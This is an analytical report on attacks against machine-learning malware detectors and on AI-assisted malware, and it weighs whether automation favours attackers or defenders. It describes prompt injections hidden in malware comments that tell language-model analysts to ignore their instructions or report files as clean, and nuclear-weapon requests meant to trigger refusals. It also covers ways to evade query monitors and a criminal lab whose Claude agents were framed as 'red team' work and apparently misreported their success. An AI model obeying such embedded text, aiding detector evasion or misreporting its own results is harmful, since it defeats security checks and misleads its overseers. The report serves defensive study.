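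Retraining a detector on new attacks can make it easier to evade if the attacks are mislabelled as harmless. This might happen if a company labels new files automatically with another detector that the attacks also fool. In Košťál and Jureček's simulation, 26.1% of the altered files from the family-labelled data evaded the detector before retraining. The rate rose to 92.8% when mislabelled attacks made up 0.5% of the training data. Retraining still helped when a tenth of the added attacks were mislabelled, but did harm when a fifth were. With the type-labelled data, it still helped when a fifth were mislabelled. The detector's performance on ordinary files hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

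Retraining also helped against phishing messages rewritten by language models. Afane and colleagues added such messages to the training data of three simple classifiers, and the classifiers' accuracy on rewritten messages improved by about 10% to 13%. They did not test the retrained classifiers against an attacker who adapted to them.

### Why do the success rates differ so much?

The malware tests differ in what the attacker learned from the target detector, the type of detector, and whether anyone ran the altered programs.

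| Attack | Target | Feedback from the target | Check that the malware worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | Research detector for Windows files | Verdicts | Fixed list of permitted changes | 10–24% |
| Best of five attack programs | EMBER | Scores or verdicts for some of the programs | Permitted changes only | 92–98% |
| AMG | Commercial antivirus products | None | Permitted changes only | 2% on average |
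| LAMLAD | Three Android detectors | None | Features added but no app built | 86–98% |
| Dante-7B | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Alerts during training | Every program run | Just over 8% |

The clearest evidence is that success varies with the type of detector. Košťál and Jureček had much less success when they aimed the same attack programs at a newer detector or tried their files on leading commercial products. Dante-7B had to get past Defender, which can monitor a program while it runs. EMBER and the Android detectors examine only a file's contents, so an attacker can mislead them with content that doesn't affect what the program does.

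Feedback helps an attacker against the detector that provides it, as the email agents show. But feedback doesn't explain the differences between studies, since LAMLAD reached 97% without it, while Dante-7B reached 8% after training on Defender's alerts. AMG's results on commercial products also show that what an attacker learns from one detector may be useless against another.

Functional checks probably matter too, but these studies can't show how much. Dante-7B, the only attack whose designers ran every program, has one of the lowest success rates, but it also had one of the hardest targets and had to write each program from scratch. The rates also have different denominators. LAMLAD's counts only apps that the detector had caught before the attack, while Dante-7B's appears to count every attempt, including programs that failed to run. To measure the effect of the check alone, researchers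 would have to run the altered files from an attack on EMBER and count an evasion as a success only if the file still does what the original did.

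## What have real attackers done against AI-based defences?

Attackers have used AI to write and test malware, and they have planted text in malware to mislead the language models that analyse it. In the main field reports from 2025 and 2026, no single attack clearly did both. Whether AI produced an attack and whether the attack exploited a learned model are therefore separate questions in each case.

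Analysts can rarely answer either question from a malicious file alone. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security lists the usual signs of AI authorship, including a tidy comment for every function, identically structured log messages, and emojis. But comments disappear when a programmer compiles the code, and many attackers scramble it further. Kaye says that, to her knowledge, she has not yet analysed any malware in her current job that was written entirely by AI.

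A record of how somebody wrote a program is much better evidence of AI use than the comments in its code. The security company Sophos reviewed a year of its response cases up to June 2026 and counted 38 incidents involving AI, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (2026). In 35 of them, criminals were targeting AI products or exploiting their brands, mostly with fake software. The clearest case of an AI-generated tool was a remote-control program that Sophos linked to a public code repository, whose history showed a human account working with a Claude coding agent over several days. In a ransomware case, the attackers' code had unusually detailed comments, which Sophos considered only circumstantial evidence of AI use.

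To answer the second question, an investigator has to know which part of the defence failed, since commercial products don't rely on learned models alone. Even if a model failed, the attacker has found a blind spot in what it learned only if random changes of the same kind would rarely have worked.

### A criminal group's test lab

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the best-documented case of criminals using AI against detectors. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) covered the report in early June. An unfamiliar computer registered in a customer's Sophos account had set off alerts for malicious files in a test folder. The investigation led to a code repository for building malware and testing it against three EDR products, from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Sophos links this work to known ransomware attacks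 and data theft.

The lab had one virtual machine for the Sophos product, one for CrowdStrike's, and a control machine with no EDR software. The attacker gave several AI agents separate jobs. One, which used Claude Opus 4.5, handled core operations and set rules for the others. Another tested tools against the EDR products, and the rest did supporting work such as documentation and setting up machines. The agents had instructions to read articles by security researchers, extract the techniques, reproduce them in the lab and report the results. The attacker described the project as a "red team" framework, meaning one for authorised security tests. Sophos thinks this was probably a way around Claude's restrictions on malware development.

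The lab produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques. At first the agents reported a high failure rate. After several rounds of changes, they reported almost universal success. The recorded test output doesn't necessarily support that claim, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. The agents may have misreported their own results. In the *Claudini* experiments, people had to exclude apparent improvements that agents had made through shortcuts.

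AI wrote some of the scripts for this attack and ran much of the testing, but people reviewed the results and took part in each cycle of changes. Sophos describes AI's role in developing the malware as limited, and says the attacker used it mainly to coordinate the work and support experiments.

There is less evidence that the attack exploited a learned model. An attacker looking for a blind spot by trial and error would repeatedly test against an installed product. But the group seems to have taken its ideas from published research, and a known technique may get past a product without exploiting anything its model has learned. Sophos does not say which component missed each file. Some files did set off alerts, which exposed the lab.

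In its annual AI security report, Sophos (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up attacks rather than producing new types. It calls the evidence for entirely new types "limited rather than absent".

### How much AI-linked malware reaches real computers?

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 different AI-linked malware files for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). The files came from Palo Alto's own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. The researchers included any file in which AI was part of how the malware worked, how it reached its victims or how its makers branded it. A program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could qualify just by having "ChatGPT" in its filename. They then searched Palo Alto's customer records for each file's hash.

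They found 12 of the 405 files, or 3%, on customers' computers. About 15 to 20 appeared among the files that customers' firewalls and computers had forwarded for analysis. Most of the others were demonstrations, files that companies had submitted to test their own defences, or ordinary malware branded as AI. Some demonstrations targeted only the computer or local network they ran on. Some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money.

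The 12 files came from five families, and their links to AI vary.

| Malware | Files | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a language model helped to write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a trojanised AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write similar installers quickly |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals data | 1 | An earlier report describes the chain of programs that delivered it as AI-enabled |
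| A fake component of a security program | 1 | Attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded bait |

Unit 42 mentions seven FunkSec files in its text but lists eight, the number needed to make twelve. Someone compiled seven versions within six days in January 2025, and Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance. The pace is weak evidence, because a programmer making small changes can also compile a new version every day.

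All 12 files triggered alerts, and Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The fake recipe app came closest to evading them. It carried a valid-looking digital signature, which an attacker needs a signing certificate, but not AI, to produce. The signature at first kept the static checks from flagging the app. Other checks then detected that the signer was rare among the customer's programs and that the file's contents looked almost random, and a cloud analysis led to the block.

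Unit 42 concludes that "The AI component does not evade detection." The data can't support such a general statement, because the search started with a list of files already identified as AI-linked malware, which left out any file that everyone had missed. The search would also have missed a rebuilt copy of a listed program, because the copy would have a different hash. The records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before the report came out, so they don't cover malware released after that period.

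Twelve is also a very small number of detections. Even if the files were a random sample of AI-linked malware, a product that misses 22% of such files would have a 5% chance of catching all 12. The uncertainty is even greater because eight of the files belong to one family.

Another security company, Arctic Wolf, found that 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analysed had no detections by signature-based antivirus software when it collected them. This suggests that much of the code was new, but not that any of it could fool a learned model. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the malware to known targeted attacks. This fits Unit 42's finding that most samples are experiments, though the rest of the malware could also have been used in untargeted attacks.

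### Text written for a language-model analyst

Security tools increasingly extract the readable text from a suspicious file and send it to a language model, which explains the code or judges whether it is malicious. Attackers have begun to target that model by putting messages to it, called prompt injections, in the file. A message placed in a comment or unused text does not change what the malware does.

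The attack works because the model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together as text. When a computer runs a script, it skips the comments because the programming language marks them as separate from commands. A language model has no equally firm rule. It should treat a sentence in the file stating that the program is harmless as evidence, and perhaps as suspicious evidence, but it may treat the sentence as information from a trusted source. If the sentence is worded as a command, the model may follow it.

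Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a file that somebody in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a badly spelled message telling the model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The program looked unfinished because it collected private files but displayed them on the screen instead of sending them to an attacker.

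Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports on a larger collection from Talos, the threat-research group of the technology company Cisco. It contains 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four families. The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no such code.

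Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. The scripts were otherwise unrelated to FRUITSHELL, so the attackers had copied only the comment. Google has seen FRUITSHELL in real operations, although Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission.

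In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman calls the method cheap but inconsistent. An attacker has little to lose by trying it, since adding a comment takes almost no effort and the malware still runs if the comment fails. The tests don't show how often companies' defences have failed because of such text.

The attack can also help the defender. Fetterman argues that the text must always be readable and is therefore always detectable. This is convincing for a comment that several attackers have copied unchanged, because a simple search will find it. New wording is harder to catch, because a defender may need another language model to recognise it, and attackers have fooled such models in tests.

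### Making the model refuse

Another version of the attack is meant to stop the analysis altogether. The security company ESET found it in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against targets in Ukraine. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), a comment in the script contains a request for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET, which calls the method GuardBreaker, believes the attackers wanted the request to trigger the model's safety rules so that it would refuse to examine the rest of the file. ESET's findings include no confirmed case in which the comment let the malware through.

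ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese article on ESET's report, describes similar attempts in public libraries of software components. One malicious Python package contained fake system instructions and material meant to trigger a refusal from the AI model. In the same campaign, researchers found instructions for the model to report the package as clean. A JavaScript package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its limit on how much text it can read before it got to the malicious code.

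These attacks target learned models, but there is little sign that AI produced them. The message in Check Point's sample had spelling mistakes typical of a careless human writer, and several of the attackers in Talos's collection had copied someone else's comment. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to a named instructor who teaches authorised attack testing. The same text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers.

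### Evidence, never instruction

Fetterman's remedy is to keep language models in malware analysis but build the tools so that they always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. If a comment described a script as a prime number generator, the tool would check the code for that calculation and treat the file as more suspicious if it found none.

This is a sound design goal, but current models can't guarantee it. Nasr and colleagues broke even a model trained to resist prompt injection, so a company also has to plan for the analyst model to be fooled.

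According to ITmedia, ESET advises that no single language model should have the authority to decide whether code is safe, and that a refusal or missing answer should lead to further checks. GuardBreaker would then draw attention to the file instead of ending the analysis. If three models each had an independent 35% chance of being misled, all three would be misled only about 4% of the time, but their errors may not be independent because the same text can fool several models. Running the malware in an isolated environment is a stronger check, because the comment does not affect what the program does.

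### Malware that asks a model for new code

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an early attempt at a program that uses AI to rewrite itself until a detector accepts it. Such a program would be close to an automated search for the detector's blind spots. Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025. It was designed to request code from Google's Gemini model that would help it evade antivirus software, and one version requested a rewrite of the whole program every hour.

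Google found no sign that PROMPTFLUX worked. Its author had disabled the function that would replace the old code, other features were incomplete, and the program couldn't break into a device or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google found the program by searching VirusTotal for uploaded code that contacted Gemini. The program's author kept uploading new versions, probably to see which ones antivirus products would detect.

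PROMPTFLUX also fails the second test. Google thinks its purpose was to evade static signatures, and a signature for the old code may miss the new version even if Gemini has no information about the detector. PROMPTFLUX requested new code without receiving a verdict on the previous version, which it would have needed to search for a blind spot. Its developer may have been collecting such verdicts by hand from VirusTotal.

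APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL in live operations against Ukraine. Disguised as an image generator, the program queried an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, for Windows commands to collect documents and information about the computer. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. The model did not rewrite the malware to get past a detector. Later samples had more obfuscation, but Google does not attribute this to the model.

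CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos described in September 2026, gives language models more control. It asks four commercial models to vote on its next action from a fixed menu, such as stealing data or making sure it restarts with the computer. It therefore doesn't need commands from a server run by the attacker, which defenders would normally look for and block. However, the copy Talos examined had placeholders instead of working access keys, and the researchers never saw it run against a real target.

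In a later report, Google linked suspected Russian groups to malware containing AI-generated decoy code. This comes closer to the laboratory attacks in which harmless additions change a detector's verdict. Decoy code might mislead a learned model in the same way, but it could also defeat a signature or waste a human analyst's time, so we can't answer the second question from its presence alone.

### What can't field data show?

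Security companies mainly see the attacks they catch. Suppose investigators discover one in ten of the attacks that get past a product. A product that stops 900 out of 1,000 attacks will have 910 on record and appear to stop 99% of them. A product that stops only 500 will have 550 on record and still appear to stop 91%. Companies usually notice ransomware when it locks their files, but a program that quietly copies data may never be recorded.

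The methods for finding AI-linked malware add another bias to these reports, because they are least likely to catch the attackers who are most careful about evasion. Talos's search tool, CAIRN, looks for traces such as embedded prompts and the addresses of AI services, so it can find malware that calls a model or contains a message for one. A program that an attacker wrote with a model on his own computer and then compiled may contain neither. Google can investigate misuse of Gemini through its own service, but it can't see how attackers use open models that they run themselves.

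Sophos saw inside the criminal lab only because one of the lab's machines was reporting to Sophos under a customer's account. A group that tested on machines disconnected from Sophos could have done the same work without alerting the company, but it could not have tested the product's online checks.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (2026) reports that Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint said in November 2026 that AI had made many attacks less effective. Her team often finds AI-generated malware that doesn't work. One group's phishing emails got worse after it adopted AI, with text that didn't match the subject line and some messages left blank. Failures like these are easier to notice than convincing phishing emails, which may pass as ordinary mail, so AI-assisted attacks could be better on average than the known examples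 suggest.

Commercial interests can distort the reports in either direction. A security software company benefits both if customers fear a new threat and if they believe its product already stops it. Unit 42 calls AI-enabled malware "a real and growing category" and reports that Palo Alto's existing products detected all of it. Both statements may be true, but outsiders can't check the second without access to customer records.

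Better evidence would link a specific change in a file to a change in the model's verdict. An investigator would need the version the product detected, the version it missed, the score its learned component gave each, and the attacker's record of what he tried in between. The lab that Sophos uncovered contained part of such a record, but its test output did not clearly support the claimed successes.

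## Does automating both sides favour the attacker or the defender?

Automation helps both sides, and experiments so far don't show a general advantage for either. When researchers let an attack program and a retrained detector compete for several rounds, the detector often wins as long as the attacker keeps making the same kinds of change. But *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that most attacks succeeded again once the attacker could make changes that the detector had never trained on.

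### The attacker's case

The defender acts first by releasing a detector, which attackers can then study for as long as customers use that version. The defender has to stop every attempt, because the attacker needs only one to succeed. Each attempt also takes little effort, especially if a program writes and tests it. Many customers run the same product, and different products miss some of the same attacks, so an attack that works once may work in many places.

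Suppose each attempt has an 8% chance of success, about the rate at which Outflank's model evaded Microsoft Defender. If the attempts are independent, the chance that twenty all fail is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, so the attacker has an 81% chance of getting through at least once. With fifty attempts, that chance rises to 98%.

Nasr and colleagues apply similar reasoning to computing time, and don't accept a defence as secure just because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

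### The defender's case

A defender can see and count attempts against a live system. If the defender locks attackers out after three failures, an attacker with an 8% chance of success per attempt succeeds only 22% of the time.

An attack may have to pass several layers, such as a scan of the file, a monitor that watches the running program and a check on network traffic. If each of three layers misses 30% of attacks, and they fail independently, all three miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. Layering works best when the defender also limits the number of attempts, because an attacker with a 2.7% chance per attempt has a 42% chance of getting through at least once in twenty independent attempts.

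The defender can also retrain the detector on attacks it has caught and, before release, run the attacker's search tools with full access to the model. *Claudini* proposes such a search as the minimum test for a defence, but leaves open whether automating both sides will favour the attacker or the defender.

### Shared blind spots

Both sums multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the attempts or layers are independent.

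Twenty programs from one language model may share the same fault. If the model has a 16% chance of success per attempt against half of all companies and no chance against the rest, the average is still 8%, but twenty attempts succeed against only 48% of companies. They would succeed against 81% if the chance were 8% at every company.

Layers can share faults too. Suppose 20% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three layers, and each layer independently misses 12.5% of the remaining attacks. Each layer still misses 30% overall, but all three together miss about 20%, over seven times the 2.7% in the original calculation. Dependence therefore makes repeated attempts less useful to the attacker and a single good attack more useful.

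McFadden and colleagues measured how often malware altered to evade one Android detector also evades another without further changes. They used malware that the detectors had caught in its original form. Across 1,764 combinations of detectors, the altered malware evaded the second detector 43.3% of the time. The rate was still 41.3% when the two detectors differed in design, features and training period, so a second detector of this kind is far from an independent layer of defence.

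### Watching for suspicious queries

Many black-box attacks submit long series of nearly identical inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such series instead of judging each input alone. It also described a way to evade this detection, query blinding, in which the attacker transforms the queries so that they no longer look alike but still produce useful answers.

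Blacklight, a later monitor for image classifiers, rounds an image's pixel values, divides the image into segments and computes a short code for each segment. It compares these codes with those of earlier queries from all accounts and rejects the image if too many match. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that six standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight.

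Feng and colleagues then used the rejections to guide their attack. It first measures how different two queries must be for the monitor to accept both. It adjusts the size of its random changes accordingly and replaces any rejected query with a new one. They tested four monitors on several data sets, and in every combination at least one attack succeeded 98% of the time or more. The additional queries would cost $1 to $18 at the prices of online services. One monitor banned accounts, but the attackers could spread their queries over an average of 2 to 21 accounts.

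When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images.

One of the four monitors protected a malware classifier. The success rate of HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the classifier's labels, rose from 0% to 100% with an average of 985 queries. The test limited the size of the changes, as tests on images do, but did not ensure that the altered inputs corresponded to working programs.

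*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a monitor that first looks for similar queries, using secret random values to make the comparison hard to fool. A security camera also sends many similar images, so the paper adds a second check, for whether the probabilities that the model returns are correlated over time. An attacker's queries produce this correlation because the attacker chooses each one in response to the model's last answer.

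In their own tests on images, the monitor detected up to 100% of attack sequences and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 42% for an earlier monitor. They report that it also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack. Even a 6% false-alarm rate could be too high in practice, because if one sequence in 1,000 came from an attacker, the monitor would raise about 60 false alarms for every real attack.

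### What does a failed attempt cost?

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count an attacker's failures separately from his other queries. A social network may ignore a thousand harmless pictures but suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × additional cost of being flagged).

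Existing attacks do badly by this measure. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach a set distance from the original image, and the classifier flagged 953 of them.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones. Suppose he wants to locate the border between "forbidden" and "harmless" to within a thousandth of the distance between two images. Binary search takes about ten queries, and the classifier flags perhaps five of them as forbidden. If he starts on the harmless side and moves in steps of a thousandth, he may need 1,000 queries, but the classifier flags only the last one.

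Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to reduce flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. In the least favourable case, a reduction by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 required 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless queries. This is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one. Limiting both flagged queries and total queries therefore constrains the attacker more than limiting either alone.

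These measures work only when the defender sees the attempts, so they don't stop an attacker who tests offline on his own copy of a product.

### Limits on feedback

Hiding a model's scores can make an image attack take more than 200 times as many queries, but it gives much less protection if the attacker already has useful changes to try. McFadden and colleagues built an attack on Android detectors in which the attacker sees only the label "malicious" or "benign". The attacker first trains a program on a substitute detector. The program learns which pieces of code from harmless apps to add to a malicious one, and when to submit the result to the real detector.

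The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time within twenty queries, using 7.4 on average. When the substitute and target models had the same design and features, it succeeded 96.6% of the time with an average of 3.6 queries. A query limit would have to be very low to stop the attack.

Adding pieces of code at random succeeded 59.4% of the time within the same limit. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the kinds of changes it could make, and learning which to choose added about 19 percentage points. The detectors often failed on altered files even when the attacker didn't search for a specific weakness.

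### Randomised and changing defences

A defender can also make the detector's answers harder for an attacker to learn from. Yang (2018, *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*) added randomness both when training a model and when using it, and reported better robustness for a random forest on spam and network-intrusion data.

But randomising a detector also lets an attacker resubmit the same file until it gets through. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a fixed model doesn't have this weakness. Suppose a randomised detector has a 90% chance of catching any malicious file each time it is submitted. An attacker who submits the same file twenty times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. A fixed detector that always catches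 the same 90% of files misses only the other 10%, however often the attacker resubmits them.

Lucas and colleagues confirmed this with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image. When they used the same noise every time, the defence was about as robust against a gradient attack, and resubmitting an image no longer helped the attacker. In another defence, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, but alternating between two noise patterns brought it back to 83%. Their argument also assumes that failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker, which isn't true if the first one gets the attacker locked out.

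Moving target defences switch between several models or replace them after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such (2023) attacked several such defences on Android and Windows data in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. Their attacker needs no more than about 100 labelled files to train a varied group of substitute models. The attacker makes an adversarial example for one substitute and submits it to the real system only if it also fools a set share of the others, such as 75%.

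Rashid and Such report high evasion rates, up to 50% higher than with earlier strategies. They were also able to work out how some of the defences selected their answers. Switching between models helps only to the extent that the models have different weaknesses, and this attack targets the ones they share. The researchers checked altered feature lists against rules meant to preserve a program's function, which is weaker evidence that the programs still work than running them would be.

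### Ensembles and behavioural monitoring

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several models, often by majority vote. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an attack on an ensemble whose members examine different features. The attacker probes the system to learn about the separate groups of features, then combines that knowledge to create inputs that closely resemble legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters for language models. Many of their attacks looked like ordinary office notes, which a filter can't block without also blocking harmless text.

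Defensive layers are more likely to fail independently if they examine different kinds of evidence. Added code that never runs may mislead a file scan but not a behavioural monitor. To evade the monitor as well, the attacker has to change the program's behaviour and still achieve the goal.

Attackers can search for such changes too. Outflank trained its model on alerts from a product that watches running programs, and McFadden and colleagues cite earlier work that used reinforcement learning to evade behavioural detectors. A company can test how much protection the monitor adds by running files that have evaded the static scan and counting how many the monitor also misses. If each layer misses 30% of all attacks but the monitor misses 80% of the files that got past the scan, the two together miss 24%, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

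### Repeated attack and retraining

Jurečková and colleagues, whose repeated retraining cut evasion from 77–96% to less than 2%, model the contest as a nested problem like the one in adversarial training. They stopped when the attack found few or no new evasive files, but progress was uneven. Against detectors for the Strab family, the attack program found 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new evasive files in successive rounds. A defender who stopped after the third round might have thought the contest was nearly over. They describe the end point as an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, but this applies only to their attack program, its fixed list of changes and one type of detector.

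*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) reports the opposite outcome. After five rounds of retraining, a random forest detector caught all the malware produced by the attack's generator. The researchers then retrained the generator against this detector, which caught only 0.29% of the next batch. Under the same procedure, the detection rate was 17% for MalGAN, an older generator, but remained 100% for a third, Mal-LSGAN.

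The detector's training data probably matters more than which side moves last. Jurečková and colleagues also let the attacker move last, adapting to the final detector, and the attacker still failed.

McFadden and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this. They put seven Android detectors through 15 rounds of attack and retraining, once with their own attack and once with APG, the earlier attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. They then tested each detector against both attacks, giving the attacks full access to the detector.

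| Attack used for retraining | Success of McFadden and colleagues' attack | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues' attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

APG always picks the change that looks best at the moment, so it keeps producing similar examples. The other attack tries more varied combinations as it learns, and the detector learns to resist more of them. Making the detectors more robust also lowered their average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing without attacks.

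In another experiment, the defender trained the detector with only half of the available code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one who could use all of them succeeded 91.3% of the time. The detector had learned to resist the changes it was trained on, but little of that resistance carried over to new ones.

Ordinary software also changes over time, so a detector needs regular updates. Updating the hardened detectors each month with 400 new samples made them much better at recognising new malware, but attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding fresh attacks to each update kept the success rate at 0.6%, with almost the same improvement on new malware. Updates therefore need not destroy robustness, but the attacker in this test used a fixed strategy learned at the start, and a real attacker could keep learning too.

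### Which side can adapt faster?

The best argument for an attacker's advantage is that nobody can list every change in advance. Nasr and colleagues expect real attacks on language models to differ from anything in a fixed training set, and the jump from 8.7% to 91.3% shows how much harm a gap in the defender's list can do. An attacker needs only one idea that the defender has missed, and automation lets him test new ones quickly.

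Those who expect the defender to do better can answer that once somebody catches a new change, the defender can add it to the training data and use full access to the model to search for variants. A defence also doesn't have to be perfect. If each success takes thousands of visible attempts, as it did for the Strab family after retraining, many attackers may choose an easier target.

The outcome then depends on how much automation speeds up each side. Jurečková and colleagues note that delays in retraining give attackers time to exploit an outdated model. Suppose attackers find a new change that evades the model every 30 days, and a company needs 10 days to discover it, retrain and release an update. Customers are exposed a third of the time. That share stays the same if automation makes both sides three times as fast. If only the attackers speed up, they find a new change every 10 days and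 customers are always exposed.

Faster retraining shortens only part of the defender's delay. The defender must also learn that an attack has got through, label it correctly and check that the new detector doesn't block customers' legitimate software.
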